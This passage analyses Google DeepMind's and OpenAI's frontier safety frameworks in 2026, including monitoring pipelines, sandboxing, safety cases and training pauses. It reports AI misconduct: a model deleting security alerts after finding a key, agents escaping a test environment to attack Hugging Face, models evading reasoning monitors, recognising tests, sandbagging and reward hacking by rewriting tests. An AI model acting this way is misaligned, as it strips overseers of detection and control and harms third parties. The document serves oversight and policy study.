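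Google DeepMind refers to the reviewers only as "the appropriate governance function", so outsiders cannot tell how independent they are. In August 2026, Google was moving the 90-person AI Responsibility team, which assesses the risks of Gemini models, from Google DeepMind to the division that handles government relations and lobbying. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), which cites Quartz, several team members feared losing independence and access to the developers. Helen King, who leads the team, said its work, staffing and access would stay the same. It is not public whether this team also approves safety cases.

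### What the framework requires during training

Google DeepMind states that its conditions on deployment safeguards do not apply to "further development". If it found, halfway through reinforcement learning, that a model could evade basic oversight, it would have to assess the misalignment risk periodically. It could continue training regardless of the results, as long as it judged the model's security adequate. It says it applies safety measures throughout training, but it does not make any particular measure a condition for continuing.

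The security condition does apply to training. The company bases its security levels on a scale from RAND, a research organisation, and recommends security level 3 for models at the acceleration level and security level 4 for those at the automation level. It acknowledges that RAND did not design the scale for such models. Security level 3 may include measures that prevent anyone from gaining access alone, and security level 4 isolates the weights further. For the three misuse levels, version 3.1 raised the recommendation from security level 2 to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The tracked level for stealth has no recommended security level.

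Google DeepMind may decide that its existing security is adequate instead of applying the higher standard for misuse, for example if its security matches that of similar models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, therefore goes too far in describing the higher standard as a commitment. The company also believes the whole field must adopt level 4.

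Checking training data for signs of tampering, one of the possible measures at level 2+, could catch an agent that tried to corrupt its successor, but no security level calls for evidence about a model's goals. The 2024 framework included the option of pausing development, which versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not repeat.

### The safety case for Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind has published one detailed safety case on misalignment. Its researchers argued in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, so they did not have to establish what the model's goals were.

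The researchers argue first that a scheming model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, which they set at the 95th percentile of human ability, to cause severe harm. They then argue that the model lacked at least one of these abilities, based on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. A model that lacks either ability is safe in this respect if both really are necessary, but low test scores do not establish safety if severe harm requires less.

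#### The external review

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested the argument as if it had to justify a deployment. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering in which reviewers break an argument into claims and look for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might fail. They mapped ways the model could cause harm and wrote three counterarguments. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

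The reviewers first tried to establish which decision the safety case supported, but could not tell from version 3.0 of the framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card whether it had played a part in the deployment decision or was only exploratory research. This may be because neither version 2.0 nor version 3.0 of the framework made this safety case a condition for release. Version 2.0 required safety cases for misuse, and version 3.0 attached no acceptance criteria to misalignment.

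Google DeepMind said the case applied to internal deployment, but did not specify which staff would use the model, for what work or under what supervision. Barrett and colleagues ask whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. If it did, the argument would need to be stronger, because a fault in software that billions of people use could do far more harm than one in an isolated research project.

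They also challenge the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The reviewers cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got through the normal checks without anyone needing to act covertly.

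The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss was too small to meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm. The reviewers used their own definition, which includes losses above $1 billion, because Google DeepMind had not given one. Both events were also accidents. A model sabotaging code on purpose would still have to get its change past the same checks, which might require some disguise. The examples therefore weaken the claim that only exceptional stealth is dangerous, but they do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused such a failure deliberately.

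The test results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model performed poorly on these tasks. Barrett and colleagues found only weak support for the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and the model might perform better with more tools or a longer memory than it did in the tests. The reviewers add that AI systems can act faster than employees and produce more work than people can realistically check. They also note that developers want models to understand their surroundings, so ordinary product improvements could invalidate the safety case.

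They still praise Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and making its tests public, and they attribute the gaps to the field's immaturity. Their standard may have been too strict if the company intended the case only as research, but it would suit the safety cases that Google DeepMind now requires before high-risk internal use at the research levels.

### Gemini 4 Argon inside Google

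Google's later reports on Gemini models follow the changes in the framework. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* applied version 3 and still described the approach to misalignment as exploratory. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments of loss of control, AI research ability and alignment.

Google was already using Argon widely inside the company while restricting its release. It withheld the model from the public at first, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that by the limited release on 30 September, Google's engineers were using Argon for daily work, including moving large bodies of code between systems. In an early demonstration, a team of Argon agents found and applied ways to save memory across Google's data centres.

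It is unclear whether the data-centre work would count as high-risk internal use. Saving memory fits neither of Google DeepMind's two examples, which are security infrastructure and automated AI research. But a faulty change across many data centres could cause the kind of widespread failure that Barrett and colleagues describe.

Google gave its internal teams and selected outside security specialists a version of Argon without cyber safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. This fits the framework's exemption for misuse by staff. Before wider release, Google wanted to strengthen its monitoring for misalignment, its sandboxes, and its defences against misuse and hostile instructions. Stronger monitoring and sandboxes would also be useful for Argon's internal work, which had already begun.

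In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the Stealth and Situational Awareness level. Google built a platform to monitor agents. The monitors examine the model's reasoning and actions, and alert a dedicated response team to problems. Google avoids using the monitors' results directly as a training signal, because that could teach the model to hide its reasoning. It also scans and hardens its training environments, though the framework does not make this a condition for training.

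Some parts of Google's AI research were becoming automated, but people remained involved, and Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration. If that finding is right, Argon had not reached the acceleration level, so Google did not need a safety case for Argon's internal use on that basis.

Mowshowitz reports that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring of that reasoning when it has an incentive to, although it then performs worse on hard tasks. Argon also recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models. The drop in performance provides some protection, since a model that hides its reasoning may fail at the most ambitious kinds of sabotage. Still, the ability to defeat monitoring resembles the old instrumental reasoning level 2, for which Google DeepMind had no mitigation and for which version 3.1 has no separate threshold.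 Google must therefore decide case by case how much such evidence matters. Mowshowitz considers such overall judgement workable at a company with a strong safety culture and useless at one that only wants to appear safe.

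## OpenAI's 2025 framework: High and Critical thresholds

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced its beta framework with version 2. Models that reach the High threshold need safeguards before deployment, and those that reach the Critical threshold also need them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. Version 2 was the first to cover the risk of OpenAI's own staff using a misaligned model, but it clearly requires safeguards against this risk only for models rated High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI launched the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity and said those safeguards were unnecessary.

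### The main rule

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger of such harm, while a Critical capability creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. The rating describes what the model can do without safeguards. The beta framework's method was to rerun capability tests with safeguards in place. In 2025, OpenAI called this method flawed and planned to assess each safeguard separately.

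A High rating requires OpenAI to apply its High security standard while it develops the model. The standard includes strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. OpenAI can otherwise continue training without evidence about the model's goals.

OpenAI has not specified which safeguards would be good enough for a model with Critical capabilities, and it promises to halt further development of such a model until it has. Even after specifying them, it would have to reduce the risk sufficiently before continuing. The requirement for extra safeguards also covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and OpenAI says its approach must withstand both malicious people and misaligned models. Misalignment could therefore prevent OpenAI from training a model under version 2, but only at or near the Critical level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before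 any model reached that level.

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents that only staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. OpenAI tests these models before deployment, and may test an earlier checkpoint if it forecasts a severe risk during development. It treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the site AI Lab Watch, objects that a developer needs an upper bound. The developer could estimate one by adding a margin for better testing methods, but OpenAI does not mention a margin.

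### What a High rating requires in each category

OpenAI tracks three categories of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It split up the beta's model autonomy category, and only the self-improvement part became a tracked category. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions (such as a complete cyberattack) without human direction, became a "research category". OpenAI studies research categories but does not consider them ready for thresholds.

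| High rating in | Security controls | Misuse safeguards for release | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | Yes, but OpenAI says only with long-range autonomy |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | No | No |

In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to equipment, it can create a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI does not require misalignment safeguards for a High model in this category, so it treats the danger as misuse.

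A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Stein-Perlman worries that AI could greatly increase human attackers' abilities before it automates anything. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

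The definition of Critical has already caused disagreement. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading they had reached Critical. But he acknowledged that "all severity levels" might require more serious exploits than the models had used, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*

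#### AI self-improvement

A model reaches High in self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable assistant with the skills of a mid-career research engineer. OpenAI compares this with how its researchers worked in 2024. Critical means that the model can improve itself recursively, in other words that it has fully automated AI research and development. OpenAI would recognise this in either of two ways:

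- The model is a research scientist of superhuman ability.
- It produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up this pace for several months.

OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Anthropic's current threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of the rate of progress. If AI made research three times as fast, Anthropic's models could therefore cross its threshold while OpenAI's models fell short of the fivefold speed-up, though OpenAI's models might still qualify as superhuman scientists.

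OpenAI's framework does not require misalignment safeguards at High, which is hard to justify because such a model would have opportunities for sabotage inside OpenAI. OpenAI describes High as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has required safety cases for some internal uses of models at its research thresholds since September 2025. Stein-Perlman tentatively wishes that OpenAI's High rating required misalignment safeguards too.

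In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz is not worried about self-improvement in models below High. He considers that threshold very demanding and expects little time to pass between High and Critical. If he is right, OpenAI would have little time after a High rating to develop the missing safeguards.

OpenAI's response to long-range autonomy could partly close the gap. OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to this ability, for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked category. A model that was High in self-improvement and could act alone for long periods might therefore need such a report. But OpenAI calls the response only potential, and has no formal threshold for the ability.

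### Safeguards against a misaligned model

OpenAI lists five claims that it could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. It gives examples of safeguards and evidence for each.

| Claim | Possible safeguards | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out the harm autonomously | None, because the claim concerns ability | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| The model applies human values in new situations | Training in values; altering the model's internal workings to control deception | Red-teaming; records of how earlier models behaved in use |
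| The model follows instructions that rule out severe harm | Training to follow instructions and a detailed specification of behaviour | Large-scale use or realistic tests |
| People and other AI systems catch harmful actions | A monitoring model; human approval; logs that nobody can edit | Red-teamers imitate or train a hostile agent, and the monitors detect its actions |
| The surrounding system prevents the harm | Limits on internet access, passwords and stored memory | Attempts to break the controls, including easier versions of them |

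For every plausible known route to severe harm, OpenAI must establish at least one of these claims. For example, if an agent might copy its own weights to an outside server, OpenAI could argue that the agent cannot reach the internet, without establishing whether it would try to copy itself if it could. This rule is useful when nobody can be sure of a model's goals, but it also allows OpenAI to rely on a single weak claim.

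Stein-Perlman thinks version 2 covers misalignment inside the company much better than the beta did. His main objection, as with the beta, is that OpenAI does not specify how much assurance it needs. Its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that he says would fit any dangerous capability because it has almost no content. A reviewer could not tell from the framework whether a monitor that caught 95 per cent of harmful actions would be sufficient.

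He is also very concerned about the claims that rest on a model's values or obedience, because OpenAI might support them with behavioural tests or the record of earlier models. A scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur during testing. For example, a model that sabotages one task in 100,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of sabotaging none in 10,000 tests. Over 10 million tasks inside the company, it would sabotage about 100.

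OpenAI's framework contains a partial answer. OpenAI describes the safeguards as illustrative and acknowledges that many of the techniques need further research. It also has a research category for models that undermine their safeguards, and if it discovers this tendency in a model, it may require its safety argument to hold up despite it. Stein-Perlman replies that this category is not reflected in the section on misalignment. The requirement would also be of little use if the model hid the tendency from OpenAI.

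Stein-Perlman's criticism is weaker where OpenAI relies on oversight. If red-teamers imitate a hostile agent and the monitors catch them, the result doesn't depend on the real model behaving honestly in a test, though it does require the red-teamers to be at least as inventive as the model. He accepts that oversight and limits on access could work well, but expects serious flaws in how OpenAI would assess them.

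### Who recommends and who decides

Before a deployment, the Safety Advisory Group receives a Capabilities Report with the test results. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper testing. If the model needs safeguards, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which describes how severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards would prevent it and how much risk would remain. The group can then recommend deployment, request more evidence, or recommend changes to the safeguards or deployment conditions. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

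As under the beta, OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) can decide without the group, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recommended in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that OpenAI take away leadership's power to override the group. It also recommended assessing the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use instead of afterwards. Stein-Perlman expects leadership to do what it wants and doubts that the group or the board would object successfully.

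OpenAI also has discretion over outside checks, and will work with third parties when it considers extra testing warranted and suitable testers are available. In the beta, OpenAI had promised independent audits of its risk ratings. Stein-Perlman says the company ignored that commitment and calls the new wording weaker but more honest.

### Adjusting safeguards when a rival does less

OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another company develops or releases a model with a High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its requirements for that category only if it:

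- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's and shares information to support this claim.

The reasoning makes sense for misuse but not for misalignment. Strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may prevent little harm if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. Google DeepMind does not list a rival's weaker safeguards as a factor for its research thresholds. OpenAI does not limit the clause to misuse, but the condition on overall risk should make the clause difficult to use as a reason for weaker internal monitoring.

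Stein-Perlman approves of the clause, though he does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals. He thinks a public promise to explain an adjustment is better than none, and that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. However, OpenAI also tells the Safety Advisory Group to consider other companies' models whenever it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. That part of the procedure does not repeat the requirement for a public announcement, so a rival's conduct might influence a decision less visibly.

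### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach High in cybersecurity. However, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, and treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

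The model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. One test required complete attacks on simulated networks, and the model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. It solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's separate test of multi-stage operations. OpenAI ruled out a High rating for self-improvement.

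During testing, in an early attempt at a simulated attack, the model set off too many alerts to complete the task. It then found a key in a log, used it to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and finished the attack. This showed that the model could sometimes disable monitoring, an ability that would be dangerous in a misaligned model used inside OpenAI. The incident was not evidence of misalignment, because OpenAI had told the model to attack the network.

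#### The complaint and OpenAI's answer

The Midas Project claimed that the High rating required misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The complaint mattered legally because California had begun requiring large AI developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

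By the launch, OpenAI had spent five months building up a system that monitored all internal use of Codex through its standard software. The system reviewed activity after it had happened, and OpenAI acknowledged that this did not prevent harm in the way an adequate Safeguards Report for internal deployment would require. But it thought the monitoring provided some evidence that the model was unlikely to be misaligned.

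The company therefore argued that the requirement did not apply. In the system card, it called its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. It promised to make this explicit in a later version. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy, citing substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy itself.

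#### What the wording supports

The disputed passage is in a table with separate columns for the capability threshold, the associated risk and the safeguards. In the risk column for High cybersecurity, OpenAI warns that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could compromise its ability to deal with all other risks. In the safeguards column, OpenAI calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Neither the safeguards column nor the threshold column mentions autonomy.

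OpenAI's reading has some basis. The safeguards are meant to reduce a risk that OpenAI describes as arising in combination with long-range autonomy, so they may have nothing to reduce in a model without that ability. The potential response listed under long-range autonomy also gives OpenAI some support, because the company would hardly need to mention a misalignment report there if every High cyber model already required one. Even then, though, the response would add something for models that are High in biology or self-improvement. Stein-Perlman, who is generally critical of the framework, also finds the role of autonomy unclear.

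The framework's structure supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI says that a model which crosses a capability threshold must have safeguards, and the cyber threshold contains no condition about autonomy. The list of misalignment claims also supports this reading, because one way to satisfy the requirement is to show, using tests of long-range autonomy, that the model cannot carry out the harm autonomously. That option would be largely redundant if models without such autonomy were already exempt.

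On the better reading, therefore, High cyber capability alone required OpenAI to address misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI could have met this requirement by arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but it would have had to present evidence for this in a Safeguards Report, which would have been difficult without a robust test. The wording is less clear than some critics claim, and OpenAI did not define "large-scale". However, a monitoring system for all internal Codex use suggests that the model's internal use was extensive.

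Mowshowitz and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, both reject OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI should have applied the safeguards even on its own reading. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, and he argues that it should have treated autonomy the same way. The framework does not explicitly require this, since OpenAI bases its threshold decisions on all the available evidence. Still, it is hard to see why OpenAI should be cautious when unsure about cybersecurity but not when unsure about autonomy.

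The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. That falls short of completing a severe attack without direction, and the model had failed the hardest simulated scenarios. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but not zero rates of covert behaviour. When told to sabotage machine-learning work, the model scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do.

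Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a company releases a model. California's Attorney General could investigate afterwards, but the office would neither confirm nor deny that it was doing so.

The argument resumed in July, when the models that broke into Hugging Face reportedly operated on their own for days. Johnston told Nolan that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. Those models were newer, so the break-in does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. But OpenAI could no longer plausibly argue that its most capable models were exempt because they lacked long-range autonomy.

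## OpenAI in 2026: new rules for the training stage

Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI could train a model well below the Critical threshold without any evidence about the model's goals. Between July and November 2026, it interrupted training twice and began to require monitoring, isolation and evidence of alignment during training. It announced these requirements in blog posts and promised to add them to the framework, but it does not appear to have published the revised framework by the end of November.

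### The July incident and the August pause

In mid-July, an agent based on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). One model was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

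The public could not use either version, so a safety check at release would not have prevented the attack. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the attack was like a new aircraft falling out of the sky on a test flight and hitting people who weren't even passengers.

OpenAI responded immediately by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each type of research work before allowing it to resume. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run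 was still on hold.

During the hold, OpenAI trained and tested at a smaller scale to see how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It let the large run go ahead on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Smaller runs can reveal problems, but good results from them do not establish that a larger run is safe, because it may produce new abilities or behaviours.

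#### Monitoring becomes a condition for training

OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents and its frontier reinforcement-learning runs, but not every training run in which a model used tools. From August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Unlike the conditions in version 2, this one depends on a model's overall capability and applies whether or not the model has crossed a threshold for biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement.

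Small detectors called activation classifiers monitor the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

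One stage would not be enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose models take a million actions in a day and 20 of them are forbidden. A detector that catches 19 of the 20 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Staff could not check them all, but a second, slower and more accurate program might discard nearly all of them. OpenAI estimates that its system adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used for the inference (running a model) that it monitors.

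OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent might therefore keep running for about an hour after the system detects the activity, even if everyone follows the procedure.

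### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its newly strengthened security requirements, and moved the model's development into isolated environments with restricted network access. It also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use, including outside training and evaluation.

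Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's training runs and tests were still waiting for secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into them first, which makes sense because that research could help it decide whether the other work should continue. Researchers would still be running the model that had caused the concern, though.

The framework called for this interruption more clearly than for any of OpenAI's others in 2026, since OpenAI promises in version 2 to halt at Critical until it has specified sufficient safeguards. In August, OpenAI wrote new security requirements and continued the part of Astra's development that met them. OpenAI could argue that these requirements specified sufficient safeguards, but version 2 gave outsiders little basis for testing that argument.

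OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity on 1 September, without having first updated its framework as it had expected to.

### The September pause

On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access that OpenAI had meant to block. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. If the halt began on the day of the incident, training resumed on 1 October.

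Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then cut off the models' internet access. In August, OpenAI had described controls to isolate only "higher-risk and untrusted workloads" from the internet. In November, it held that all frontier training should happen without live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

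Version 2 does not make an incident of this kind a reason to stop training. Like Anthropic over the summer, OpenAI paused in response to what its models had done, without a threshold requiring it to. OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause in arguing for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

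### Safety cases for reinforcement learning

On 28 September, apparently while the training was still paused, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. Under these guidelines, a developer would have to document why a reinforcement-learning run is safe before continuing it. The technical part has three pillars, which The Indian Express lists as alignment training, containment and monitoring.

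#### Alignment training

Suppose a coding model earns a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests, and it rewrites the tests so that the program passes. If this earns the reward, the model becomes more likely to cheat on the next task. This is called reward hacking, and a model that does it across thousands of tasks may learn a general habit of getting around restrictions.

OpenAI recommends using both AI agents and manual review to remove such opportunities from the training data, and adjusting the graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. It also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set specific blocking thresholds for this. Presumably a run that passed such a threshold could not continue until the developer had dealt with the problem.

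Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model could learn to hide its intentions. OpenAI's research in 2025 found that a model can do this when it knows about the monitoring, as AFP notes. Google avoids using its monitors' results directly in training for much the same reason.

#### Containment and monitoring

To test containment, OpenAI recommends repeatedly using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack its own defences, after analysing whether the exercise is safe. The targets include the sandboxes, the research systems that host them and every service a model could reach during training. The checkpoints need to be current because a newer model may escape a sandbox that contained an older one. But a checkpoint that was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, would make the defences look stronger than they are.

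Under the monitoring pillar, OpenAI recommends a live system with high recall, meaning that it misses few misaligned actions. Serious alerts should reach a person on call and be able to pause the run automatically before it does harm. OpenAI also recommends keeping transcripts of agents' actions in write-once storage, so that neither an agent nor a careless employee can alter them.

#### Who may stop a run

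According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The reviewers might include the head of a research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run should also be accountable for its safety case and any incident response, and OpenAI suggests considering this in their performance reviews.

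The veto is stricter than the rule in version 2, under which the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership can decide without it. With individual vetoes, one unconvinced reviewer could stop a run. But everyone named works for OpenAI, and a vice-president of research may want the run to finish more than anyone else does.

If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, people had to decide to pause. The new rule covers cases where nobody is awake or paying attention, a realistic danger when training continues overnight.

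Developers should also be able to trace how they have used a model that turns out to be misaligned. That model might have written training data for other models or graded their answers, and developers would then need to remove the effects.

#### What the guidelines leave out

OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express points out that they do not apply to internal or external deployment. A safety case for an agent's reinforcement learning would therefore not establish whether OpenAI's engineers should then use the agent to write training code.

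The guidelines are also tentative, and OpenAI expected to change them. OpenAI said on 18 November that it had introduced safety cases as a process and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This is firmer than the September statement, but it doesn't show that the safety cases are already as rigorous as OpenAI would like.

### Research, internal use and release

In its November account, OpenAI places its new rules within the three stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

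During training, when OpenAI is least certain of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It runs models with few privileges, separates them from the underlying computers with virtual machines and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. To test this isolation, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out, reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from.

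An agent repairing software for an employee needs to read the code and perhaps messages about the fault, so a sandbox that blocked all of this access would prevent the work. For internal use, OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. It watches especially for models that bypass restrictions or send sensitive information to the wrong places, and it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. The monitoring system it described for GPT-5.3-Codex in February covered internal Codex use and reviewed activity only afterwards.

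OpenAI also built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research project has no shutdown mechanism of its own. Control Room does not reduce the time people may need to recognise a problem and decide to stop the job.

The safety review fills an important gap, because version 2 has rules for particular capability ratings but no general condition for moving a model from training into staff use. OpenAI now says that it evaluates both the model and the safeguards before that move. It assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, a standard that leaves about as much to judgement as version 2's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk. The Safety Advisory Group may review the outcome,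 with oversight from a board committee, but the wording does not require the group to do so.

#### GPT-6.2 Astra inside OpenAI

Before widening its internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, OpenAI evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and created Control Room, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The model, released on 17 November, was the first OpenAI released to the public that met the High threshold for self-improvement.

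In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI describes how such a model could do harm as a researcher. It might alter evaluation results, generate unsuitable training data, add vulnerabilities to research software or mislead researchers about an experiment. These actions could look like ordinary work and cause no immediate damage, but if checks missed them, they could weaken the safety measures for later models. Research agents might also obtain passwords or model weights.

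OpenAI's tests gave mixed evidence about whether it could rely on GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment. The model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading a monitor that read its reasoning.

Mowshowitz expects that monitoring written reasoning will soon have little value in the cases that matter most. He accepts that, for now, monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. He gives OpenAI credit for increasing its monitoring and checking alignment, but doubts these steps would be enough if a model were seriously dangerous.

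#### Outside assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to assess its models and safeguards. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

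Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It will test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

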